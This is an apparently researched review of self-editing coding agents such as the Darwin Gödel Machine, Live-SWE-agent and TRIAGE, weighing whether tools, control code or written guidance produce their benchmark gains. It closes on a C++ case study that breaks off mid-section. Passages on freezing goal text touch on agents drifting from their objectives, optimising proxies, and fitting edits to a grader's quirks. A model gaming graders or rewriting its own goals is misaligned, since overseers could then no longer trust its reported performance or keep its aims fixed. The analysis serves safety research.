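# Which parts of self-edited coding agents produce their measured gains, and what that means for freezing their goals

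## Self-editing coding agents, their parts, and how a gain is measured

A coding agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act on a codebase. The model reads a task, requests a command or a file edit, receives the result, and continues until it submits a change. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, define an agent as a model plus a harness, which is everything except the model. Many researchers use "scaffold" to mean much the same thing. The smallest of the eleven harnesses whose source code they read, mini-SWE-agent, has roughly 100 lines, while the big commercial ones run to a million. The parts that a self-editing agent can change are its prompts, tools, control code and memory.

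A self-editing coding agent rewrites its harness and leaves the model unchanged. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's parameters and Σ is the harness, which consists of prompts p, memory m, tools T and control logic g. Self-editing changes only Σ, so if the benchmark and computing budget stay the same, a higher score must come from something in Σ or from luck in the measurement. Researchers disagree about which part of Σ deserves the credit, with some pointing to tools and control code and others to written guidance.

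### The edit-and-test loop

A run starts from a seed agent, usually a very simple one. In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) began with a model that had a command shell as its only tool and a short prompt with three rules of behaviour. They kept the seed bare because they could not have told whether a gain came from the loop or from the seed if the seed had already been fitted to the benchmark.

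In each round of their loop, the agent attempts every task in a benchmark twice, and a grader, the program that runs the benchmark's tests, marks each attempt as solved or not. A second agent reads the logs and writes up why attempts failed. A proposer, the agent that decides which edit to make next, reads those write-ups and changes files in the harness. For each edit, it records its evidence, the tasks it expects to fix and the tasks that might break. The loop checks those predictions against the next benchmark run and reverts edits that did not work as predicted. After ten rounds, which took about 32 hours in total, Lin and colleagues took the version with the best score. The proposer could write only inside the harness folder. It could not change the grader or the model's settings, which prevented it from raising the score by disabling the tests or allowing more reasoning time.

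Other systems vary this loop. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an earlier self-editing coding agent, keeps an archive of past versions and searches over it, whereas *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) follows a single line of versions for three rounds. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the loop to its last step, in which a candidate is tested on a validation set and replaces the current agent only if it passes. "Self-editing" is a fairly loose term for all of these systems. Lin and colleagues, for example, use a separate proposer that shares only its underlying model, GPT-5.4, with the agent it edits.

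### What the agent can edit

A tool is code the model can call and the description it reads before calling it. By the end of Lin and colleagues' run, the plain shell had become a 1,364-line program that looks through files near each command and shows the model hints about what the task requires.

Control code runs around the model's calls, whether or not the model invokes it. It covers retries, patch validation, the choice among several candidate patches, and hooks or middleware, which are code triggered at set points while the agent works. The same run produced a hook that triggers when the model tries to finish and forces a final check designed to resemble the grader's.

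Memory holds short written lessons from earlier tasks, which the harness shows to the model on later tasks. Lin and colleagues' agent ended with 12 lessons, on topics such as performance margins and the layout of source packages. Yang and colleagues cap the size of the memory and admit only rules that could help on other tasks, so the proposer has to distil what it learned.

Prompts are the text that the model reads on every task. The evolved prompt in *Agentic Harness Engineering* had 79 lines of general rules for how to work. Some harnesses also contain skills, which are written workflows that the model loads when they seem relevant, and sub-agents, which do parts of a job for the main agent.

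These parts overlap. A tool's description is prose, so an edit classified as a "tools" change may consist entirely of advice. The same advice can also go in several places. "Run the failing test before submitting", a rule from Yang and colleagues' harnesses, could be a line in the prompt, a memory lesson, or a hook that runs the test itself, even when the model would have ignored the prompt. Their proposer usually puts persistent guidance into the prompt or memory, help that depends on the state of the run into a hook, and anything executable into a tool, but it doesn't have to. Any claim that "prompts" or "tools" produced a gain therefore depends partly on how edits were sorted among the parts.

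### Goal statements and procedural instructions

A prompt can contain two kinds of text that matter very differently for safety. A goal statement specifies what the agent must achieve and what it must not do, such as "fix the reported bug without changing the public interface". A procedural instruction specifies how to work, such as "check that the code compiles before you submit". Yang and colleagues' seed agent has little besides the goal, a description of the task and the protocol for committing a change, so most of the text their loop adds is procedural.

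The wording of an instruction does not always show whether it is part of the goal or a procedure. "Never modify test files" reads like a prohibition, but Yang and colleagues count it as a working discipline. Their grader applies its own hidden changes to the test files, and if the agent has edited the same files, the changes collide and a correct fix scores zero. To classify such a line, it helps to ask whether the user would still want it obeyed if it lowered the score. A company that treats its tests as a specification would, so for that company the line is part of the goal. For a loop that added the line because collisions were making correct fixes fail, it is procedure.

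People who worry that an agent's goals may shift after deployment want to freeze its goal text, meaning that the agent may edit its tools but not that text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that an agent that modifies its own system prompt may drift from its original objective and come to optimise a proxy for it. A better file editor, by contrast, seems to change how well the agent works but not what it works towards. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) presents the fullest version of the proposal, a design with five layers of goals, from an immutable safety constitution at the top to the current task at the bottom. Lower layers may narrow higher ones but never override them, and any change to the agent's founding mission needs the owner's approval. The stated motive is goal misgeneralisation, where a system competently pursues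 the wrong goal. *Ouroboros* (2026) describes a looser arrangement, in which a self-editing coding agent may rewrite its code and prompts but cannot delete or demote a core of five principles. A freeze on text is also easy to police, because a prompt edit is "visible and diffable", as *Layered Mutability* (2026) puts it, so anyone can compare the new text with the old.

Lin and colleagues already have a partial freeze in their loop, since the proposer may add rules to the seed's prompt but may not delete the original ones. They present this restriction and the locked grader mainly as ways to block shortcuts and keep gains attributable to harness edits.

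### The benchmarks

Most of the evidence comes from four sets of programming tasks. The best known, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the text of a real issue and the code from before the fix. The grader then runs hidden tests on the agent's solution. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, and the rest check that nothing else broke.

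SWE-bench Verified has lost much of its standing. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, published by OpenAI on 23 February 2026, announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's reviewers had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs, and they found material faults in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of them. In one case the tests import a function by a name that the task never mentions, so a correct fix under any other name fails. OpenAI also found that every frontier model it probed could reproduce original fixes or details of the task text for certain tasks, which means that this material was in their training data. It recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, which it has since audited as well.

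Others have reached similar verdicts. The research organisation Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. The evaluation company Vals AI has archived its own *SWE-bench Verified* page because scores had saturated. The leader, Claude Opus 5, stood at 97.00% on 1 September 2026. Even a valid pass does not mean that a project would accept the patch. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three of the benchmark's projects to review patches that the grader had accepted, and reported that many would not be merged.

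These faults distort a comparison between a seed agent and its edited descendant less than they distort a ranking of models, because both agents use the same model, with the same memorised fixes. But tasks that the model has memorised, or that no reasonable fix can pass, leave little room for a harness to affect the score, and an edit that fits the agent to a grader's quirks still counts as a gain. Scores also depend on the conditions of the run. When Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits together in February 2026, scores for the models it re-evaluated rose significantly.

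Polyglot, from the makers of the coding tool Aider, is a set of self-contained programming exercises in six languages. Terminal-Bench 2 has 89 tasks that an agent carries out in a command-line terminal, of which 4 are officially labeled easy, 55 medium and 30 hard. Multi-SWE-bench extends the repair of real repositories beyond Python. Yang and colleagues use eight languages from it, with 20 tasks in each to evolve the harness and 50 others for the final test.

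### Four kinds of evidence about a component

The easiest evidence to collect is a count of how many surviving edits changed prompts and how many changed tools. This count shows which parts the proposer worked on most, but not how much those edits contributed to the gain, since one line of control code may matter more than forty lines of advice in a prompt.

Score changes along a lineage, the chain of versions from the seed to the final agent, give better evidence of which edits produced the gain. If the score jumps after the version that introduced a new file editor, the editor is a plausible cause. But a version often contains several edits, each edit is added to all the earlier ones, and some of the jump may be noise.

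A swap-in test puts one evolved component into the seed agent, leaves everything else unchanged, and measures the change in performance. Lin and colleagues did this for memory, tools, middleware and the system prompt in turn. A leave-one-out test removes one component from the finished agent and measures the loss. The two tests can give different results for the same component, for instance when two components do the same job and either one suffices.

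### Sampling error

All four kinds of evidence except the count rest on solve rates, and a solve rate is an estimate. Suppose an agent solves a randomly chosen task with probability p. One attempt then has variance p(1 − p), the average over n independent tasks has variance p(1 − p)/n, and the standard error, the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one, is the square root of that:

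standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For an agent that solves 50% of 200 tasks, the standard error is √(0.25/200), or about 3.5 percentage points. For one that solves 30% of 60 tasks, it is √(0.21/60), or about 5.9 points. If the seed and the edited agent are each tested on their own random sample of tasks, the error of the difference between them is larger by a factor of √2, which makes it about 5 points in the first case and 8.4 in the second. Chance alone could therefore easily produce a gain of five points on 60 tasks. Running both agents on the same tasks reduces the error somewhat, because a hard task is hard for both. Running each task several times also helps, but using the extra runs on new tasks would help more if the aim is to learn how the agent does on tasks in general.

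### The best of many candidates

A self-editing loop tries many versions and keeps the one with the highest score, which biases the winning score upward, on top of the noise. If ten equally good candidates each have a true solve rate of 50% and are each scored on a separate set of 200 tasks, the winner will score roughly 55.4% on average, even though no edit had any effect. This is because the highest of ten draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 1.54 standard errors above the mean. With a true rate of 30% and 60 tasks per candidate, the winner will average about 39%. The bias grows with the number of candidates and shrinks with the number of tasks. It is smaller when all candidates face the same tasks, since only luck within each task then separates them. But with shared tasks, the loop may keep edits that really do help on those tasks and nowhere else.

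Lin and colleagues report a rise from 69.7% to 77.0% on Terminal-Bench 2, but they picked the best of ten rounds on the same 89 tasks, with two attempts at each. If the 178 attempts are treated as independent, the standard error near 70% is about 3.4 points, so even if none of ten candidates were a real improvement, the best could score up to about five points too high by chance. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because the finished harness also beat the seed on those tasks by 2.3 to 10.1 points with other models and reasoning settings, in runs that were not used for selection. On SWE-bench Verified, however, whose tasks were new to the loop, the harness scored 75.6% and the seed 75.2%, a difference well within sampling error. The edits may suit Terminal-Bench 2 in particular, or the model may have had little left to gain on the older benchmark.

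The usual remedy for selection bias is to hold out a set of tasks that the loop never uses. Yang and colleagues hold out 50 tasks and run each three times, so their final scores are free of this bias. Their choice of edits is still noisy because it relies on 20 tasks, where a single pass at a 50% solve rate has a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

Cai and colleagues account for estimation error in their rule for adopting edits. Let Z be the share of attempts that the current agent fails, and L the amount that a candidate adds to the overall score through tasks from the failed group. On tasks from the successful group, let the candidate's expected score change by at most δ on average, in either direction. The overall change is then at least L − (1 − Z)δ, because in the worst case the score on the successful group falls by the full δ. If the agent fails half its tasks and δ is 4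 points, L has to exceed 2 points. None of these quantities is known exactly, so the rule allows a margin of error for each. With margins of 3 points on L, 3 on Z and 2 on δ, the estimated L has to exceed 3 + 0.53 × 6, or about 6.2 points, before the loop may adopt the edit. If the loop generates a pool of candidates, the margins have to cover all of them together, so larger pools generally need wider margins. The rule is most restrictive for agents that already score near the maximum. An agent that solves 97% of a benchmark can gain only 3 more points, so with margins like these no edit could qualify.

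## The view that tools and control code produce the gains

A language model can reach a codebase only through its harness, so a bad tool can stop it from submitting a fix it has correctly worked out. For example, the editor might require rewriting a whole file to change one line, or report success when an edit did nothing. Advice to the model won't help much with these defects. On this view, self-editing agents gain mainly by repairing them and by adding control code, which runs whether or not the model follows instructions.

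The most detailed evidence comes from the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), because its developers published the code changes that led to their best agent. The main improvements named in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) are all tools or control code: better editing tools, management of long conversations, and a kind of peer review in which a model compares candidate patches.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine searches

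The original Gödel machine is a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber in which a program rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for a practical coding agent, so the DGM tests each rewrite on a benchmark instead. Its seed agent has two tools. One runs shell commands, and the other is an editor that can show, create or overwrite whole files. A short prompt gives the location of the code, the problem to solve and the way to run the project's tests.

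In each iteration, the DGM picks a parent from its archive of earlier agents. A separate model reads the log of one of the parent's failed attempts and proposes a feature, following a prompt that favors some kinds of features over others. The parent then writes that feature into a copy of its own code, and the grader tests the resulting child. The child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit a codebase, even if it scores poorly. In the SWE-bench run, 51.3% of the new agents met that condition.

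The choice of parent depends on an agent's solve rate α and on n, the number of its children that can still edit code. Each agent gets a weight

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

and its chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The exponential term favours high scorers, with a value of 0.047 for an agent that solves 20% of its tasks and 0.5 for one that solves 50%. Dividing by 1 + n moves the search away from agents that already have many children. After nine working children, the 50% agent has a weight of 0.05, about the same as a childless agent at 20%. Weak agents therefore always keep some chance of becoming parents.

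The DGM tests each child in stages because testing is expensive. A pass over 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), the model that both wrote the edits and attempted the tasks. Each child first attempts 10 tasks, which show whether it can edit code at all. If it can, it attempts 50 more. If it solves over 40% of these 60 and ranks among the archive's top two, it attempts another 140, for a total of 200. The whole run of 80 iterations, each producing one new agent, took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

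The score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% for the seed to 50.0% for the best agent. Even if the seed's figure comes from only 60 tasks, the standard error of the difference is about 6 points, so sampling error can't explain a 30-point rise. OpenHands, a hand-designed open-source agent, solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks with the same model.

On Polyglot, using OpenAI's o3-mini, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the subset of tasks that guided the search. Zhang and colleagues then ran the seed and the winner on the full benchmark, where the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The winner scored about 7 points lower on the full benchmark than on the subset, while the seed's score hardly changed, as selection bias would predict. They did not retest the SWE-bench winner on new SWE-bench tasks, and 153 of its 200 tasks come from one project, the web framework Django. But it also solved 28.9%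 of Polyglot, which its search had never used, so much of its gain was not specific to Django. The gains also carried over to some other models.

### The edits behind the best SWE-bench agent

Six code changes separate the seed from the best SWE-bench agent. The earliest adds a function that rejects a finished patch if it is empty or changes only test files. After a rejection, the harness restores the original code and starts the model again, for up to three attempts in total. That is control code, but the harness also adds text to the instruction for each new attempt, explaining that earlier attempts produced empty patches or changed only test files and requesting changes to the main source code. The check is fairly crude because it recognises tests by the beginning or end of the file path, so a file such as package/tests/test_io.py is treated as source code.

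The next change lets the editor show a range of lines instead of the whole file. This is a tool edit, but it adds no new ability, because the description of the seed's shell tool already includes instructions for printing lines 10 to 25 of a file with `sed`. The edit lets the model do this in the editor without a separate command.

The next edit, string replacement, removes the editor's overwrite command and adds one that swaps an exact piece of text for another. If the old text is missing from the file or occurs more than once, the tool changes nothing and returns an error that identifies the problem. The model no longer has to reproduce a thousand lines to change three, so it is much less likely to damage the rest of the file.

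The agent next gained a way to handle conversations that exceed the model's context window, the limit on how much text it can process at once. The seed detected the resulting error but did not handle it. The new code has the model summarise everything except the last two messages, replaces the older messages with the summary, and calls the model again.

The two remaining changes rework the retry loop. The loop used to stop at the first acceptable patch, but now it tries to collect three. It runs the project's regression tests on each candidate to check that existing behaviour still works, and a model then chooses among the candidates using the patches and the test reports. Because the limit is still three attempts, every task now gets all three. The seed's code already had functions for running regression tests and for having a model choose between patches, and the edit connected them.

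The final change adds a record of attempts. Before each new attempt, the harness gives the model its earlier patches with their test scores and reports, and prompts it to fix their weaknesses or take a different approach. The harness now selects the patch with the highest test score and uses the model only to break ties.

| Edit | Type | Text that the edit adds or changes |
|---|---|---|
| Patch check with retries | Control code | A note on why earlier attempts failed |
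| Viewing by line range | Tool | The editor's description |
| String replacement | Tool | The editor's description and its error messages |
| Summary of long conversations | Control code | A request for the summary, and the summary itself |
| Three candidates | Control code | A note asking for a different approach |
| Record of attempts | Control code | Earlier patches, scores and test reports |

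None of the six is purely a prompt edit, but all of them change something the model reads. A defender of the tools view can reply that most of this text is useful only because of the code behind it. The retry note about a rejected patch depends on code that detected the problem, and no prompt writer could have supplied the test report in advance. This reply seems right for the record of attempts, but less clearly so for the retry note, because a line in the original prompt telling the model to change source files and not just tests might have prevented many of the rejections. Zhang and colleagues report no run with the note removed, so we can't tell from their results whether its benefit depends on the code.

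The scores along the lineage give some idea of which edits helped most. The agent with string replacement, number 24 in the archive, solved 40.5% of its tasks. It had the patch check and both editor changes but not the later edits, so about 20 of the 30 points had been gained by then. The summary, the candidates and the record of attempts together account for the other 10 or so. The score fell below the parent's at iterations 4 and 56, and the earlier drop probably came with either the patch check or the viewing option. That edit may have done harm at first, or the drop may be noise, since most agents attempted only 60 tasks.

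The best Polyglot agent gained much the same features in a separate run. It makes up to three attempts, runs tests after each, and gives the results to the model. Its editor gained line ranges, string replacement, insertion and an undo command. The agent later gained code that parses test output in several programming languages and writes recommendations for the next attempt, such as "Focus on resolving runtime errors first". That recommendation is a procedural instruction, but it appears only when the parser has counted errors. The similarity between the two runs supports the view that these features provide something the seed needed. Two independent discoveries would be stronger evidence, but both runs began with similar agents and used the same model to write the edits.

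### What extra attempts are worth

A retry can raise the score without making any single attempt better. Suppose that 20% of an agent's attempts succeed and 25% produce a patch that the harness can detect as invalid. A second attempt takes place only if the first was invalid, which has a probability of 0.25, and a third only if both were, which has a probability of 0.0625. If the attempts are independent, the solve rate over three tries is

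0.20 × (1 + 0.25 + 0.0625) = 0.2625

or about 26%. The agent also makes 1.31 attempts per task on average, so its inference cost rises by about 31%, in proportion to its solve rate.

Assuming independence tends to overstate the gain, because a model that produces an invalid patch for a task will often produce another when it retries. If the agent produced only invalid patches on one quarter of the tasks and none on the rest, the retries would add nothing and the solve rate would stay at 20%. The true gain at these rates is between zero and six points.

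The same formula gives a rough idea of how much the DGM's patch check could contribute. For retries alone to raise an agent's score from 20% to 40.5%, about 63% of all attempts would have to be empty or test-only, and the attempts would have to be independent. That rate is possible for an agent whose editor can change a file only by rewriting it, but it is high, so the two editor changes probably account for a good part of the early rise.

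Collecting three candidates can do more, because it also gives the agent another chance after a patch that looks valid but is wrong. If each attempt independently succeeds 20% of the time, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is 1 − 0.8³, or 48.8%. The seed could therefore nearly match the DGM's final score with no improvement to its tools, but only if the harness always picked a correct patch when it had one. In practice the seed would fall well short. On the same assumptions, an agent at 40.5% would reach 79%, but the DGM's agent reached only 50.0%, even with the conversation summary and the record of attempts as well. Either its attempts tend to fail on the same tasks or it often picks the wrong patch.

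The final agent thus makes three full attempts at every task, plus test runs and sometimes a model call to break a tie, while the seed makes one attempt. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their better agents cost more to run, but add that some expensive agents scored worse than cheaper ones. A fairer comparison would give the seed three attempts and the same method of choosing among them. Without that comparison, we can't rule out that part of the last 10 points came from extra computation that the seed could also have been given.

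### One feature, two implementations

How much a better editor raises the score depends heavily on the details of the editor. Zhang and colleagues compare two agents from the same run, numbers 6 and 24, which both tried to add finer-grained editing. Agent 6 solved 23.3% of its tasks and agent 24 solved 40.5%.

The published code suggests some reasons. Agent 6 kept the overwrite command and added two modes, one that edits by line number and one that replaces a piece of text. The text mode changes every occurrence in the file without warning, whereas agent 24's string replacement works only if the text occurs exactly once. In both new modes, a safety check compares the first three and last three lines of the file before and after an edit, and cancels the edit if either group has changed too much. This check would usually block an edit as ordinary as adding a function at the end of a file. The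 model would then have to rewrite the whole file, as the seed did.

The 17-point gap reflects more than the two designs, because agent 6 started from the seed's original editor while agent 24 already had line-range viewing and the patch check. The 23.3% figure is also consistent with 14 of 60 tasks solved, which would give a standard error of about 5.5 points. The two written proposals seem to have been swapped in the appendix, since the one above agent 6's code describes string replacement. Still, the comparison shows that counting "editor improvements" would give a helpful edit and a nearly useless one equal weight.

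### What the DGM's own comparisons test

Zhang and colleagues also ran three altered versions of the search. In one, the seed agent wrote every edit, so improvements to an agent never helped it make further edits. In another, the DGM kept no archive and always edited the latest working agent. In the third, which they call greedy, the DGM always chose the highest-scoring agent as the parent.

| Search | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
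|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Seed writes all edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Greedy choice of parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

These figures measure how well each search finds good agents but provide little evidence about which parts of a good agent matter. All four searches could edit tools, control code and prompts freely. If the version without an archive had reached 50%, its best agent might have contained the same string replacement command. Only a swap-in or leave-one-out test would show what the command contributes, and the published comparisons include neither.

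When the seed agent wrote all the edits, the SWE-bench score still rose from 20.0% to 39.0%, so most of the gain did not require an agent that had become better at editing itself. This bears indirectly on the tools view, because it shows that an ordinary model with a basic editor could find many of the useful changes. Smaller differences between SWE-bench scores deserve less weight, since each score seems to come from a single run and luck can affect a search. The full DGM's Polyglot results were consistent over three runs, with a mean of 40.7% and a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

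*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, a paper from October 2026, reports higher scores for later searches of this kind: 56.7% and 78.3% on a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks, the second with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Because the underlying models differ from the DGM's, these scores can't show that the newer harnesses are better.

### The Self-Improving Coding Agent

*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites, among older results, the Self-Improving Coding Agent's rise from 17% to 53% on a random subset of SWE-bench Verified. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, built this agent from a much richer seed than the DGM's. Their seed could open, close and overwrite files, run shell commands, and pass work to sub-agents for coding, problem solving and reasoning. An overseer, an additional model call made about every 30 seconds, checked whether the agent was stuck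 or had strayed from its task. Most of the system ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with o3-mini for the reasoning sub-agent.

The loop is simpler than the DGM's and resembles the DGM's greedy variant. It stores every version, and the best one so far writes the next. Each version is ranked by a weighted score. The benchmark score counts for half, and cost and speed count for a quarter each, measured against limits of $10 and 300 seconds per problem. An attempt that runs out of time loses half its weighted score. The run lasted 15 iterations and cost about $7,000.

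Robeyns and colleagues list 14 edits, and by their descriptions 12 of them create or refine tools for editing files and finding code. Another changes the control code that routes the main agent's file-editing tasks, and the last tidies up the agent's tests. They describe none of the 14 as mainly a prompt change. The agent first built a "smart" editor that picks an editing method to suit the change. Later it wrote a symbol locator, which parses Python code into its grammatical structure to find where a function or variable is defined. The SWE-bench score was 27% in the iteration before the locator and 47% in the iteration that introduced it.

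A jump like that isn't reliable evidence that the locator helped, because the scores are noisy. They come from 50 tasks, with a standard error of about 7 points near the middle of the range. The score fell from 44% at iteration 12 to 27% at iteration 13, then rose to 53% at iteration 14, where the edit only made the locator parse less code. Each new version also builds on the best one so far, which isn't always the one just before it. The overall rise is too large to be noise, but the table isn't enough to reliably attribute it to particular edits.

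The time limit also affects the measured gains. Robeyns and colleagues caution that their 300-second limit probably lowered the initial scores, and that much of the early improvement came from faster file editing and lower cost. An agent that has to rewrite whole files may run out of time on a task it could have solved in ten minutes. A better editor then produces a large gain, which is real for anyone working under the same limit. With a longer limit, the editor would probably have mattered less.

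The gains were largest on tasks that involve handling a codebase. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competition-style programming problems, the score rose less, from 65% to 71% over the whole run. A separate run on mathematics and science questions showed little improvement, and the edits there included components meant to make the model reason more systematically. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that such components may interrupt the way a model has already been trained to reason. This fits the tools view, since it is easier for a harness to give a model a missing file editor than to improve its thinking. But o3-mini alone already scored 87% and 79% on the two question sets, which left less room for any edit to help.

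The paper reports no test with a component removed, so the only evidence that tools produced this system's gains is the list of edits and the pattern of scores.

### Live-SWE-agent

*Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests this more directly. Its agent starts each task as mini-SWE-agent, with only a shell and no long search beforehand, and writes its own tools as small scripts while it works on the problem. It does not carry the scripts over to the next task.

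Most of these scripts edit, view or search files, much like the tools that the other two systems developed. One example, the agent's editing script, could help because it prints a warning when the text to be replaced isn't in the file. If a model uses sed instead, sed changes nothing and returns a success code without a warning, so the model may carry on as if it had fixed the bug. The agent's search script skips irrelevant folders, shows the code around each match and stops after 20 results, which keeps the conversation short. Other scripts are specific to a single problem, such as one that prints binary library catalogue records in readable form.

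On all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, Live-SWE-agent scored higher than mini-SWE-agent with each of four models:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Live-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 59.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 68.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 70.6% | 75.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 77.4% |

The gains of 3 to 5 points are small compared with the DGM's 30, and any one of them could be partly chance, but they are all in the same direction. Costs stayed similar for three of the models and rose from $0.56 to $0.68 per task for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. On the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, the agent solved 45.8%, against 43.6% for SWE-agent, a harness of nearly 7,000 lines with hand-built tools. That difference is within sampling error, so the improvised tools did about as well as the hand-built ones.

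*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey that sorts systems by what they edit, puts Live-SWE-agent under tools. It puts the DGM and the Self-Improving Coding Agent under "agent code", a label that could cover tools, control code and prompts alike. This makes Live-SWE-agent the clearest of the three cases for tools in particular, and Xia and colleagues did run it with tool creation removed. They used Claude 4.5 Sonnet on 50 random tasks from SWE-bench Verified:

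| Version | Solved | Tools created per task |
|---|---|---|
| No tool creation | 62.0% | 0 |
| Tool instructions in the initial prompt only | 64.0% | 2.92 |
| Tool instructions and a reminder after each step | 76.0% | 3.28 |

Removing tool creation lowered the score by 14 points, or 7 tasks out of 50, with a standard error of at most about 9 points. In the same comparison on all 500 tasks, tool creation added 4.8 points, which is the better estimate of its effect with this model.

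The middle row is hard to reconcile with the tools view. With instructions only in the initial prompt, the agent made nearly as many tools as the full version but solved only one more task than the agent given no such instructions. Almost all of the gain on these 50 tasks appeared when the harness added a written reminder after each command, asking the model to reflect on its progress and consider whether a new tool would help. Xia and colleagues think the reminder leads the model to write tools better suited to the problem. It may also help because it makes the model stop and think. Separating these explanations would require a version that asks for reflection without mentioning tools. Chance could also account for much of the gap.

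Live-SWE-agent's tools also originate in text. The agent differs from mini-SWE-agent only in what the model reads, including an instruction that it "should at least create a simple edit tool". The model creates the tools by following that instruction, and a weak model may follow it badly. With the same text, GPT-5-Nano's score on the 50 tasks fell from 44% to 14%, because it misunderstood what the tools were for and often got stuck in a loop.

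## The view that written guidance produces much of the gain

A model can fix a bug correctly and still fail the task by submitting other code that doesn't compile or by skipping a test that would have exposed a mistake. It needs no new tool to avoid this, because a shell is enough to compile a program and run its tests. On this view, much of what self-editing adds is advice that gets the model to do things it can already do. Live-SWE-agent's results on 50 tasks are some evidence for this, since most of the gain appeared only with a written reminder. Yang and colleagues provide stronger evidence, because their loop almost never wrote a tool and still raised some scores by more than 70 points.

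### The TRIAGE loop

Yang and colleagues call their loop TRIAGE and let it edit the harness's prompt, memory, hooks and tools. The prompt includes a task template, the text that surrounds each issue when the model receives it. Memory holds at most 12 lessons of up to 400 characters each, and the loop rejects any lesson that names a particular task or repository path. The hooks are up to two Python functions, one that runs before each call to the model and one that runs after each command. The tools are shell scripts, which the harness lists in the system prompt with a description and an example. Prompt text and memory reach the model in the same way, so they differ only in what the loop may write in them.

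The seed's only tool is a shell, and its hooks and memory are empty. It contains no advice about tests or builds, so any such advice in a finished harness came from the loop.

In each of three rounds, the agent attempts 20 tasks in one programming language. A model then examines every failed attempt together with the grader's own records, and the proposer edits the harness. The same model attempts the tasks, diagnoses the failures and writes the edits. To choose the best version, the loop computes

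selection score = s − 2ρ

where s is the solve rate and ρ is the fraction of tasks solved by the best version so far that the new version fails. A version that solves 60% of the tasks but has ρ = 0.1 therefore gets 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40. This penalty discourages edits that help on some tasks by breaking others.

Yang and colleagues then run the winning version on the held-out tasks, along with the seed and mini-SWE-agent, the small human-written harness. Each gets at most 80 steps and $1.50 per attempt, so the evolved harness can't win by making longer attempts. But the comparison leaves out the cost of the search. They acknowledge that they did not test whether spending the same total budget on extra attempts would have worked as well.

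### Scores across eight languages and three models

The table gives held-out solve rates in percent. DeepSeek is DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and arrows run from the seed to the evolved harness.

| Language | Claude Haiku 4.5 | mini-SWE-agent with Haiku | DeepSeek | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 12.9 → 87.1 | 61.9 | 34.3 → 65.7 | 22.9 → 27.1 |
| Java | 2.9 → 82.9 | 51.4 | 24.3 → 54.3 | 22.9 → 28.6 |
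| C | 30.0 → 81.7 | 75.0 | 38.3 → 65.0 | 28.3 → 36.7 |
| JavaScript | 31.5 → 75.9 | 68.5 | 38.9 → 59.3 | 33.3 → 31.5 |
| TypeScript | 34.6 → 86.5 | 65.4 | 44.2 → 63.5 | 46.2 → 44.2 |
| Rust | 11.1 → 72.2 | 31.5 | 18.5 → 35.2 | 24.1 → 20.4 |
| Go | 13.0 → 37.0 | 25.9 | 18.5 → 33.3 | 22.2 → 22.2 |
| Python | 75.0 → 73.2 | 72.6 | 73.2 → 66.1 | 67.9 → 67.9 |

Outside Python, the average gain was 55 points with Haiku, 23 with DeepSeek and less than 2 with GPT-5-mini. The standard errors of these gains are about 7 to 10 points for Haiku and DeepSeek. Chance can't explain Haiku's results, but DeepSeek's gains in Go and Rust are only about two standard errors from zero.

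The final tests were probably smaller than the stated 50 tasks with three attempts each. That design would give 150 attempts per score, but no whole number of successes out of 150 rounds to 12.9% or 87.1%. Those two scores fit 9 and 61 successes out of 70, and the other scores fit totals between 52 and 70. The paper also counts only 2,820 held-out attempts, while the stated design would require 7,200 for the seed and the evolved harness alone. The published standard errors seem to reflect the smaller samples, so the large gains still hold.

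The human-written harness, mini-SWE-agent, also gives some support to the written-guidance view. With Haiku, it beat the TRIAGE seed by 49 points in both C++ and Java. Extra tools can't explain that lead, because mini-SWE-agent gives each model only a bash shell on SWE-bench's Bash Only leaderboard, and the seed has a shell too. The remaining explanations are mini-SWE-agent's prompts and control code.

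### C++ with Claude Haiku 4.5

The C++ run with Haiku shows how a few sentences can have a large effect. The seed solved 2 of the 20 tasks used for evolution, and the loop traced 16 of its 18 failures to the same mistake. The model had changed the source code, often correctly, and then added test cases to the project's existing test files to check its fix. These conflicted with the grader's hidden test changes, so none of the target tests ran and the attempt scored zero.

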